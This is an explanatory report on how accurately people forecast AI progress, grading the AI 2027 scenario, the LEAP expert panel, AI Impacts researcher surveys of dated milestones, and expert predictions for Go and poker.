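The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes how AI systems might automate programming and then AI research, and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Because it gives many figures for specific dates, its writers could check it against events.

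*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) expresses each result as a pace relative to the AI 2027 scenario. If a quantity takes six months to reach a level that the scenario has it reaching in three, its pace is 50%. The overall pace on the numerical predictions was about 65%, so the scenario overpredicted progress. That figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, partly because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule.

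The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June, but it did so in October.

The research speed-up, meaning how much faster AI software improves because researchers have AI tools, was well behind the forecast. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) said its starting estimate for early 2025 had been too high because it predated an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025 the speed-up had reached roughly the level the group had assumed for the start of the year. The group called the grade "arguably" unfair because there had been real progress from a lower starting point. The speed-up was still lower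 than predicted, so the forecast counts as an overprediction.

The grade for time horizons depends on which comparison is used, because the published chart contained an error. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks. Progress on its 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario's dates, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the published chart.

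A pace below 100% would not show that the group's own best guesses were too early. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team saw 2027 as close to the most likely year for the automation of all human work, while the lead writer's median had moved later by publication. Lifland's own median for an AI as good as the best programmers was 2030. A median falls later than the most likely year when long delays are possible, as they are here, so a scenario built around the most likely year should usually run ahead of events.

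In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in which predictions were counted, because the update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The research speed-up still had the lowest pace, but the largest error was on public concern. The group also counted its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 as a miss.

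By September 2026, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year at that point, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

The writer Ramez Naam judges the scenario much more harshly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. By his reckoning, the scenario overstated the length of the real tasks models can do by more than a hundredfold. But its curve forecast METR's measure, which uses tidier tasks and the working time of a skilled programmer new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that the scenario's writers expected real work to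 be harder. Most of the gap he finds is therefore between METR's test and real work, and the forecast of the test itself was much closer.

The AI Futures Project's errors have also changed direction. During 2025, the group pushed back its expected dates for advanced AI, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that over the previous three to five months, AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group had expected.

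### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, gathers forecasts from computer scientists, economists and other experts, from superforecasters and from the public. Most of its questions run to 2030 or later, so the outcomes of only a few are known.

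The clearest underprediction was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

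A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, which makes each worth almost 7 points. When the panel answered, the four best models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. The median expert forecast a score of 14%, or about two problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and Todd, a panel member, gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight. The median forecast was therefore too low, even allowing for the small size of the test.

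In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low, and later results could still exceed the other two medians in the more than seven months left in the year.

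LEAP also has one result on adoption, which was an underprediction. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. The panel began only in the summer of 2025, so forecasters were looking only a few months ahead, and a small gap at such low levels can come from an outdated starting figure. Still, this is the most direct measure of use in any of these sets.

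Driverless cars would make a better test, because the common view is that forecasters expect too much of them. The median expert predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The public's median forecast was 12%. Reaching 20% would require the share to slightly more than double every year for six years. It is too early to know whether either forecast is too high.

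The median expert also gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, though mathematicians have not yet validated the solution. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to find new ideas.

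#### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's most quoted result cannot be scored like an ordinary forecast. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and predicted what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for actual progress. The institute initially reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability that experts gave to that scenario.

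The online post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected to the survey's options and its reporting. Even the slow scenario has AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. No option described little or no progress, so the options could lead respondents to expect more. One of the report's authors replied that choosing the slow scenario as "best matching" also covered anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

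The objection about reporting is easier to settle, because a predicted share of votes doesn't reveal a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is an 80% chance that 10% will choose it and a 20% chance that 75% will. Both expect 23% on average, but the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning a majority and the second thinks it has a one-in-five chance. The institute accepted this point and changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

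### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, research speed-up and public opinion, and closed it on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The forecasts are for the end of the year, so scores for 2026 are provisional.

In January, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. A month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra soon judged her forecast too low, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's measurements can barely support either forecast. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

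Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, looks much closer. She expected it to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. In the summer the AI Futures Project put it at 161 and rising by 15 points a year, which would bring it to about 167 by the end of the year. The gap looks smaller on the index partly because of its scale. Naam notes that the 80% time horizon has doubled with about every five points on the index, so a forecast that is five points too low, or a few months of progress, corresponds to a time horizon forecast that is too low by a factor of two.

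Revenue is again growing faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Cotra's median forecast for December, which included xAI, was $110 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion might prove too high.

These early results are censored, because a forecast that is too low can be identified before the year ends, but one that is too high can't. Todd wrote in October that almost everyone had underestimated progress, but his list of forecasts for 2026 was bound to lean toward underestimates. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts have the same problem, since they were for the end of 2026 and the best score passed them a year early. The forecast of AI use at work doesn't, because it came due at the end of 2025.

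### The forecaster or the subject

The groups differ most clearly on benchmarks.

| Forecasters | Benchmarks | Company revenue | Other quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd, to 2023 | Too low | Not asked separately | Computing power and papers too high |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | Close, with errors both ways | Too low | Public concern too high |
| Cotra, 2025 | Mostly too high | Too low | Public concern too high |
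| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench too high | Slightly too low, then much too low | Valuation, research speed-up and public concern too high |
| LEAP panel, 2025–26 | Too low | Superforecasters too low for 2026 | AI use at work too low |

On benchmarks, the direction of the error depended largely on who was forecasting. General crowds and expert panels expected too little progress, while people who thought human-level AI was near were about right or expected too much. Todd similarly finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The ranking isn't stable, though. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

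These groups also answered different questions in different years, so the table can't separate differences between forecasters from differences between periods. In the AI Digest survey, everyone answered the same questions. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate over one year. Those who expected them later did slightly better, by a margin that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39).

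For revenue, however, the enthusiasts, the superforecasters and a scenario built around very fast progress all predicted too little, so the error depended on what was being forecast rather than on who was forecasting. Forecasters had only a short record of AI revenue to extrapolate from, and revenue grew several-fold in a year. It is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a firm can pay for AI tools that do little for it, but it does measure what people choose to spend on AI outside any test.

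By contrast, the AI Digest respondents, Cotra and the *AI 2027* team all expected public concern to rise much faster than it did. They belong to the same small community and may all have assumed that other people would soon be as worried as they were.

A longer record also does not show that practical matters are harder to forecast than research. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018. Counting partial successes as half, its ten predictions about adoption, products and company behaviour scored 75%, and its sixteen about research scored 63%. Hardware scored 44% and investment 38%. These categories are small, and the grades are the report's own. The report attributes most of its misses to timing. For example, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year.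 This happened, but later.

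## Surveys of AI researchers on dated milestones

AI researchers have predicted when machines will be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, have collected these predictions in four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The first round is the 2016 survey that Levermore graded. Because one group of people predicted dates for physical, linguistic, mathematical and game-playing tasks at the same time, their errors can show whether the kind of task matters.

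### Who answered, and what "feasible" means

Grace's team writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals.

| Round | People invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| June to August 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 2,778 | 15% |
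| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052 | 10% |

The 2016 figures come from Scott Alexander's article in Asterisk, and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The latest round appeared in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), 1,580 is the number left after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

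Low response rates can bias a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace and colleagues compared samples of both groups in 2023 and found no strong bias overall, but people working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied. The team behind the 2024 round thinks it probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Those researchers are the most likely to know about unreleased systems, so having too few of them could make the forecast dates too late. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive.

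The survey has 32 milestones that go back to 2016. Respondents say when each will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The forecasts are hard to grade because a public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task can also be feasible for years without one. If labs lost interest in the video game Angry Birds, for example, graders would mistake a lack of effort for an overprediction.

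Several of the game milestones also limit practice, so they measure how quickly a system learns as well as how strongly it plays. In Go, the system must beat the best players after practising on only as many games as they have played, roughly 50,000. In another milestone, it must beat human novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

### How the question changes the answer

Half of the respondents give the years by which they think a task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The two forms should produce matching answers, but fixed periods usually produce later dates. In 2023, respondents asked for years gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those asked about fixed periods.

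The wording of a survey question can change whether a forecast turns out too early or too late. One milestone in the 2016 survey was sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes. Alexander reports that respondents asked for a year put the 50% point at about 2020, while those asked about a ten-year period gave a 50% chance by 2026. By his reckoning, AI reached the milestone in 2021, so the first group slightly overpredicted progress and the second underpredicted it by about five years.

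Levermore graded only the answers from respondents who were asked how many years a milestone would take, because none of the fixed periods in the other version of the question had ended when he wrote. Alexander's dates match the graded answers almost exactly. The ten-year periods ended in the summer of 2026, so the other half of the 2016 survey can now be graded. Respondents in that half gave a 27.5% chance that AI could compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 within ten years, whereas those asked for a number of years said the chance would reach 50% in ten years. Because fixed-period answers tend to predict later arrival, grading them would probably show more underprediction.

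Respondents were even less consistent about human-level AI. In 2024, their 50% date for machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their date for every *occupation* was 2098. The date for tasks had been 2061 in the first round, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Nobody can check these dates yet, but a 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that many respondents have no settled view.

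### Two gradings of the 2016 round

Levermore estimated that the researchers' answers implied nine milestones would be reached by February 2023, and that ten had been. Both figures are rough. He got the nine by estimating the chance that the answers implied for each milestone and adding up the chances. He gave four milestones about a 5% chance, fourteen 15%, six 30%, five 55%, two 80% and one 90%, which add up to just over nine. The ten was also a judgement, and he thought the true figure could be anywhere from seven to 15.

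This match was close partly because two smaller errors offset each other. The researchers had thought eight milestones more likely than not. By Levermore's estimates, about five of these should have happened, and four did. The four that did not happen were beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, the 20-minute Atari test and folding laundry. Of the 24 milestones the researchers had thought less likely than not, about four should have happened, and six did: writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining a program's moves in a game, and filming a scene from a new angle. Levermore concluded that text and code had moved faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

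Alexander compared each milestone with its median date and counted six early and six late, which he took as a sign that the researchers had no consistent bias. The dates in his table suggest that at least seven were late. AI reached two of these, sorting very long lists and answering factoid questions, a year after their median dates. It had missed the dates for five others: the four in Levermore's list and phone banking. The only outcome he found outside the researchers' range was Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by 2022.

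The two graders agreed on which milestones in the 2016 list AI had reached, except for writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore ruled in February 2023 that AI had not reached this milestone, while Alexander ruled that it had done so in 2023, the median forecast year. Alexander counted the 2022 date for phone banking as missed, but Levermore considered it not yet due, allowing an extra year because "feasible" means achievable within a year.

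Alexander also judged two milestones inconsistently. In his table for the 2016 survey, he judged that AI could transcribe speech as well as people by 2022 and film a scene from a new angle by 2021. In his table for the 2022 survey, he marked both as unreached. Had he kept his first rulings, he would have counted eleven early arrivals in the second table instead of nine.

### The 2022 round and censoring

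By Alexander's account, the 2022 respondents did far worse. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates, and none arrived on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. Alexander describes these eight as falling outside a 90% interval, but the range between a forecaster's 10% and 90% dates is an 80% interval.

The 2022 survey has no late milestones in that result only because of censoring. When Alexander wrote in 2023, all 32 median dates were still in the future, the earliest being 2024 for Angry Birds, so no milestone could be late yet. The 2016 list was less affected because some of its dates had passed by 2023.

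The eight big surprises are better evidence because they can be compared with the number the researchers expected. If the researchers had given each of the 32 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by early 2023, they would have expected about three to arrive by then. The judges Alexander cites found that nine had.

Three of the nine milestones in that comparison had been reached before the survey took place. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the researchers' median date was 2027. According to Alexander, AI could write simple Python code and sort unfamiliar images by 2021, but the median date for both was 2025. Grace's team had kept every old milestone in the list so that the rounds would match, and Alexander wondered whether questions about things that already existed had made people doubt themselves. These errors were about what AI could already do, and a confusing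 question may partly explain them.

Judges thought ChatGPT had reached five of the survey's milestones. OpenAI released it in November 2022, less than four months after the survey closed. The surveyed researchers had expected those milestones to take between four and ten years. They underpredicted all five, but because a single product accounts for them, this is closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

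Some of those rulings were also generous. The factoid milestone requires a system to answer *any* easily searchable question better than an expert with internet access. The game milestone requires it to explain its moves concisely and completely in any computer game that machines play well. A stricter judge could have ruled that ChatGPT met neither standard in 2022, which would make the surprise smaller.

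By October 2026, only five of the 32 median dates in the 2022 survey had clearly passed. AI had reached three of those five milestones by 2023, so only Angry Birds and StarCraft could so far count as late. Half of all the medians fall in 2027, so the survey can't be graded fairly for at least another year.

### Both lists in late 2026

By contrast, most of the median dates from the 2016 survey have now passed. The median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones, and that period ended in the summer of 2026.

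The direction of many errors is now clear even without new evidence. A milestone that AI had reached by 2023 still counts as reached. One that AI had not reached by then was late if its median date had already passed. The rest are undecided because AI may have reached them after the 2023 gradings. The table applies these rules to 20 milestones and adds newer evidence on mathematics.

| Type | Milestone | Reached | 2016 median | 2022 median | Rulings from |
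|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code | Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026, early | 2025, already reached | Levermore, Alexander |
| | Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026, early | 2027, early | Levermore, Alexander |
| | Answer questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026, early | 2032, early | Levermore, Alexander |
| | Explain a program's game moves | 2022 | 2026, early | 2031, early | Levermore, Alexander |
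| | Transcribe speech as well as people | 2022 (disputed) | 2026, early | 2027, early | Levermore; Alexander rules both ways |
| | Answer factoid questions | 2022 | 2021, late | 2026–27, early | Levermore, Alexander |
| | Sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021, late | 2027, early | Levermore, Alexander |
| | Write a school history essay | 2023 (disputed) | 2023, on time | 2025, early | Alexander; Levermore disagrees |
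| | Handle phone banking | Not by 2023 | 2022, late (disputed) | 2027, undecided | Alexander |
| Images | Sort unfamiliar images into classes | 2021 | 2020–21, on time | 2025, already reached | Levermore, Alexander |
| | Film a scene from a new angle | 2021 (disputed) | 2026, early | 2027, already reached | Levermore; Alexander rules both ways |
| Mathematics | Match the best Putnam competitors | Probably by 2026 (disputed) | 2051, early | 2027, early | *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* |
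| | Prove publishable theorems | In part by 2026 (disputed) | 2066, probably early | 2037, probably early | Cotra |
| Games | Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019, on time | 2027, already reached | Levermore, Alexander |
| | Beat the best Angry Birds players | Not by 2023 | 2020, late | 2024, undecided | Levermore, Alexander |
| | Beat the best StarCraft players from video | Not by 2023 (disputed) | 2021, late | 2025, undecided | Levermore, who changed his ruling; Alexander |
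| | Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | Not by 2023 | 2021, late | 2027, undecided | Levermore, Alexander |
| Physical tasks | Fold laundry | Not by 2023 | 2021–22, late | 2027, undecided | Levermore, Alexander |
| | Build any Lego set | Not by 2023 | 2026, undecided | 2027, undecided | Levermore, Alexander |
| | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | Not by 2023 | 2026, undecided | 2032, undecided | Levermore, Alexander |

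The other 12 milestones are also undecided. Four involve translation or reading aloud, and two involve songs. The others are writing a bestselling novel, recognising an object from one picture, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, and three more games. AI may have reached many of these since 2023, so the number of milestones reached early could rise considerably.

The researchers' largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 they thought AI would take 35 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard competition for university students. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 concluded that leading models meet or exceed human ability in competition mathematics. AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Neither result is a Putnam score, and matching the best entrants is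 harder than earning a medal, so it is still open to dispute whether AI has reached the milestone. But the 2016 forecast would be right only if AI fell short until 2051.

The theorem milestone is stricter. AI must "routinely and autonomously" prove results that top journals would publish, and must choose the theorems itself. The AI agents Cotra described, which settle open questions but reportedly can't explain their work well enough, meet it only in part. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to reach this milestone in 22 years and to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 (preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before doing either.

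The survey provides much less evidence about physical tasks because it included only three. The laundry milestone requires a system to work as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee. The researchers expected this by about the start of 2022, but AI had not managed it a year later. Alexander and Levermore both judged it unmet, although Alexander's table gives the standard as "the best humans", which is stricter than the question. For the Lego milestone, a robot without specialised hardware must build any set from the pieces and instructions. For the race, a two-legged robot must beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. Both of these had ten-year medians and could not have been late when Alexander and Levermore wrote, so laundry is the only evidence here that researchers expected too much of robots.

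The pattern in the table may partly reflect forecast lengths rather than types of capability. All the 2016 milestones that arrived early by 2023 had median forecasts of ten years, and all the late ones had medians of six years or less. This roughly fits Amara's law, but censoring would produce the same pattern, because a ten-year forecast made in 2016 could not yet be late in 2023.

Of the 15 milestones with a median forecast of ten years, ten involved language, code, images or music, and AI had reached six of them by 2023. The other five were two games, two physical tasks and the virtual-world problem, and AI had reached none. If the six early arrivals were distributed at random among the 15, all six would fall in the first group about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the milestones were grouped after the results were known and several of the six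 depended on the same kind of system, the large language model. Milestones with short medians show a similar split. AI reached the two language and code milestones a year late, and had not reached the three games or the laundry milestone by 2023.

The direction of the error seems to differ by type of task in the 2016 survey. Researchers underpredicted AI progress in language and code over ten years and overpredicted it in games and laundry over five. This fits the common view on physical tasks but not on games, although the handicaps in the game milestones make that result hard to generalise. Phone banking is a language task in which AI must handle unusual requests from real customers without annoying them more than human staff do. If Alexander's ruling is right, this milestone was late even though AI did well on other language tasks. That is what one would expect if researchers underpredicted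 performance on tests and overpredicted performance in real use, but one disputed milestone can't settle the question.

### Whether researchers knew what would come first

A survey could get the overall pace right and still be wrong about which tasks would come first. In the 2022 round, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). The researchers expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, but it had not done so when he wrote.

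The 2016 round gives little evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones at random, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they did. But he shuffled them only once, and a shuffled forecast is easy to beat because it assigns high chances to the wrong tasks. Someone who expected nine milestones to be met, but had no idea which, could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. The researchers may have known a little more than this comparison suggests, because Levermore's method rounded their probabilities down, which made their score somewhat worse.

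The correlation is low partly because the 2022 median forecast was the same, five years, for 16 of the 32 milestones. So many ties limit how high the correlation can be, especially if AI has reached only nine of the 32. A later grading could produce a different figure.

Alexander suspects that respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a fairly hard problem. If people always answer "six years", their forecasts for something that happens in 2023 will look good if they were asked in 2016 and bad if they were asked in 2022. He found that the median milestone date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The dates for the eight milestones that researchers had thought most likely in 2016 moved later by about five and a half years on average. One of them, poker, moved eight years later even though AI had already reached it. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents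 had taken part in 2016, so these changes can't show whether individual researchers became more cautious.

Researchers' expected date for human-level performance at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT's release. But Grace and colleagues found that only 21 of the 32 milestone dates moved earlier, while 11 moved later, and the average change was one year.

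These results limit what readers can infer from the surveys about any single capability. In 2016 the total number of milestones researchers predicted was close to the number achieved, but they underpredicted progress in language and code and overpredicted it in games and laundry. Someone who relied on the total would have expected too much progress in household robots and too little in automatic programming.

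## Expert expectations for Go, poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

Researchers in the 2016 survey were too optimistic about several game milestones, most of which limited how much a system could practise. Go, by contrast, is the standard example of a capability that arrived years before experts expected. The famous victories came from systems without such limits, most of which had played far more than any person could in a lifetime.

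### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Chess programs search through possible moves and replies, then score the resulting positions with a formula that mostly counts pieces. In *Go-bot, Go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explained why this method fails in Go. A chess player has about 40 possible moves per turn, while a Go player can have more than 250, and a Go game lasts several times as long. There is also no simple way to score a position, because the worth of each stone depends on all the others.

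In July 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, as saying, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go ..." Wei repeats the quote in *Notch one more for computers*. It took less than 19 years. An engineer who had helped build Deep Blue came much closer in 2007, when he predicted a world-champion Go machine within ten years, though he wrongly expected it to use brute-force search, as Deep Blue had.

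Go programs improved quickly after about 2005, when researchers adopted Monte Carlo tree search. Using only the rules, the program plays many random games from the current position to the end and concentrates on the moves that win most often. In 2009 one such program, Fuego, beat the leading professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small 9-by-9 board. The best programs still needed a head start on the full board, where Crazy Stone beat a top professional with a four-stone advantage. By 2014 progress had slowed. Schaeffer and colleagues believed that programs would "eventually" match the best players, but gave no date.

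When Wired asked Rémi Coulom, the developer of the Go program Crazy Stone, in 2014 how long it would take a machine to win without a head start, he said "I think maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. In the same year Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told the New Yorker he didn't know if it would be enough even for a company to hire a team of experts and use a hundred times more hardware than anyone had before. On a Go players' forum, one participant in the thread *The Electronic Holy War* thought Norvig was "putting it lightly".

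Google's subsidiary DeepMind ran something close to Norvig's experiment within two years. In October 2015, its program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in a private match, which Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced in *AlphaGo* the following January. David Fotland, who had written a Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. If Coulom's ten years was his median, his forecast was about eight years too late.

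AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. One identified promising moves and the other estimated who was winning, so the program could search far fewer moves and evaluate them better. DeepMind trained the networks first on games between people and then on games AlphaGo played against itself.

#### The match against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in a five-game match in Seoul for a $1 million prize. Neither side had a head start, and each had two hours of thinking time per game. Lee Sedol had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but said that in a year or two the result would be hard to guess (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*).

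Most professionals agreed with him. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Lee Sedol match schedule announced* collected their comments. Ke Jie, another leading professional, had thought no machine would beat a person for at least ten years, and still expected Lee to win in March. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, was more cautious. He said Lee would win easily if AlphaGo had stayed at its October level, but nobody outside DeepMind knew how much it had improved since.

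AlphaGo had improved a great deal. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1, and after the first game Lee said "I never imagined that I would lose" (American Go E-Journal, *AlphaGo Defeats Lee Sedol in First Game*, 2016). His forecast was badly wrong about the match but only a year or two off about the date. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0.

Outsiders had also heavily favoured Lee, according to Motherboard. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters and shows a final crowd forecast of 98% for AlphaGo, but the question closed three hours before the third game, when AlphaGo had already won two. Before the match, one user gave AlphaGo 5%. He reasoned that Fan Hui would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet Fan had won two against AlphaGo, so AlphaGo must be weaker than Lee. But Fan's two wins came in informal games with less time per move,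 and Lee faced a version of AlphaGo from five months later. The user's forecast received a Brier score of 0.90. Another user asked a superforecaster to explain a forecast of 8%, apparently on the same question.

#### Who saw it coming

A few people forecast Go well. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published on the eve of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Miles Brundage reports that he had asked Michael Bowling how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling, who built a program that essentially solved a simpler form of poker, said five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years, a date that proved one year too early. Brundage thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of beating Lee.

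Brundage attributes the surprise to experts extrapolating from the work of small teams. Facebook had one or two people on its Go program, while DeepMind had 15 to 20. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and Brundage could find no rival that used more than about 36 CPUs. More hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. He also reports that game AI experts at a gathering about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress.

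On this account, the experts misjudged who would try more than what was technically possible. That explains Coulom's error persuasively, but it does less to excuse the professionals, who knew by January 2016 that DeepMind was trying and still expected Lee to win.

### Poker

Poker, by contrast, is hard because players can't see each other's cards. A program can't simply work out the best move in each position, because an opponent who notices that it bets only on strong hands will fold whenever it bets. The program has to bluff at the right rate.

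In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days (Spice and Allen, 2017, *Top poker pros face off vs. artificial intelligence*). An earlier Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, had lost a similar contest in 2015. Betting sites offered odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against Libratus, according to Tuomas Sandholm, one of its developers, as quoted in Carnegie Mellon's *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*. Those odds imply a 17% to 20% chance of winning.

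Libratus won about $1.77 million in chips, or nearly $15 a hand in games where the larger forced bet was $100. That margin is better evidence of a bad forecast than the upset alone, which would be weak evidence at those odds. The organisers reduced the role of luck by dealing mirrored cards to pairs of professionals, and a lead of that size over that many hands was far too large to attribute to chance. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) reported that Jimmy Chou, one of the four professionals, admitted that he and his colleagues had underestimated Libratus.

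The lead also grew faster as the match went on. After 49,240 hands Libratus was ahead by $459,154, a little over $9 a hand. It won about $18 a hand after that. Overnight, its developers had it repair weaknesses that the professionals had found during the day. The professionals' fatigue may also have contributed to the faster gains.

Libratus had learned its basic strategy by playing against itself and shifting toward choices that would have done better in earlier hands. Its successor, Pluribus, used the same idea for the usual six-player game. In 2019 it won about $5 a hand at the same stakes against groups of five professionals over 10,000 hands. Training took eight days on a single server and cost about $150 in rented computing.

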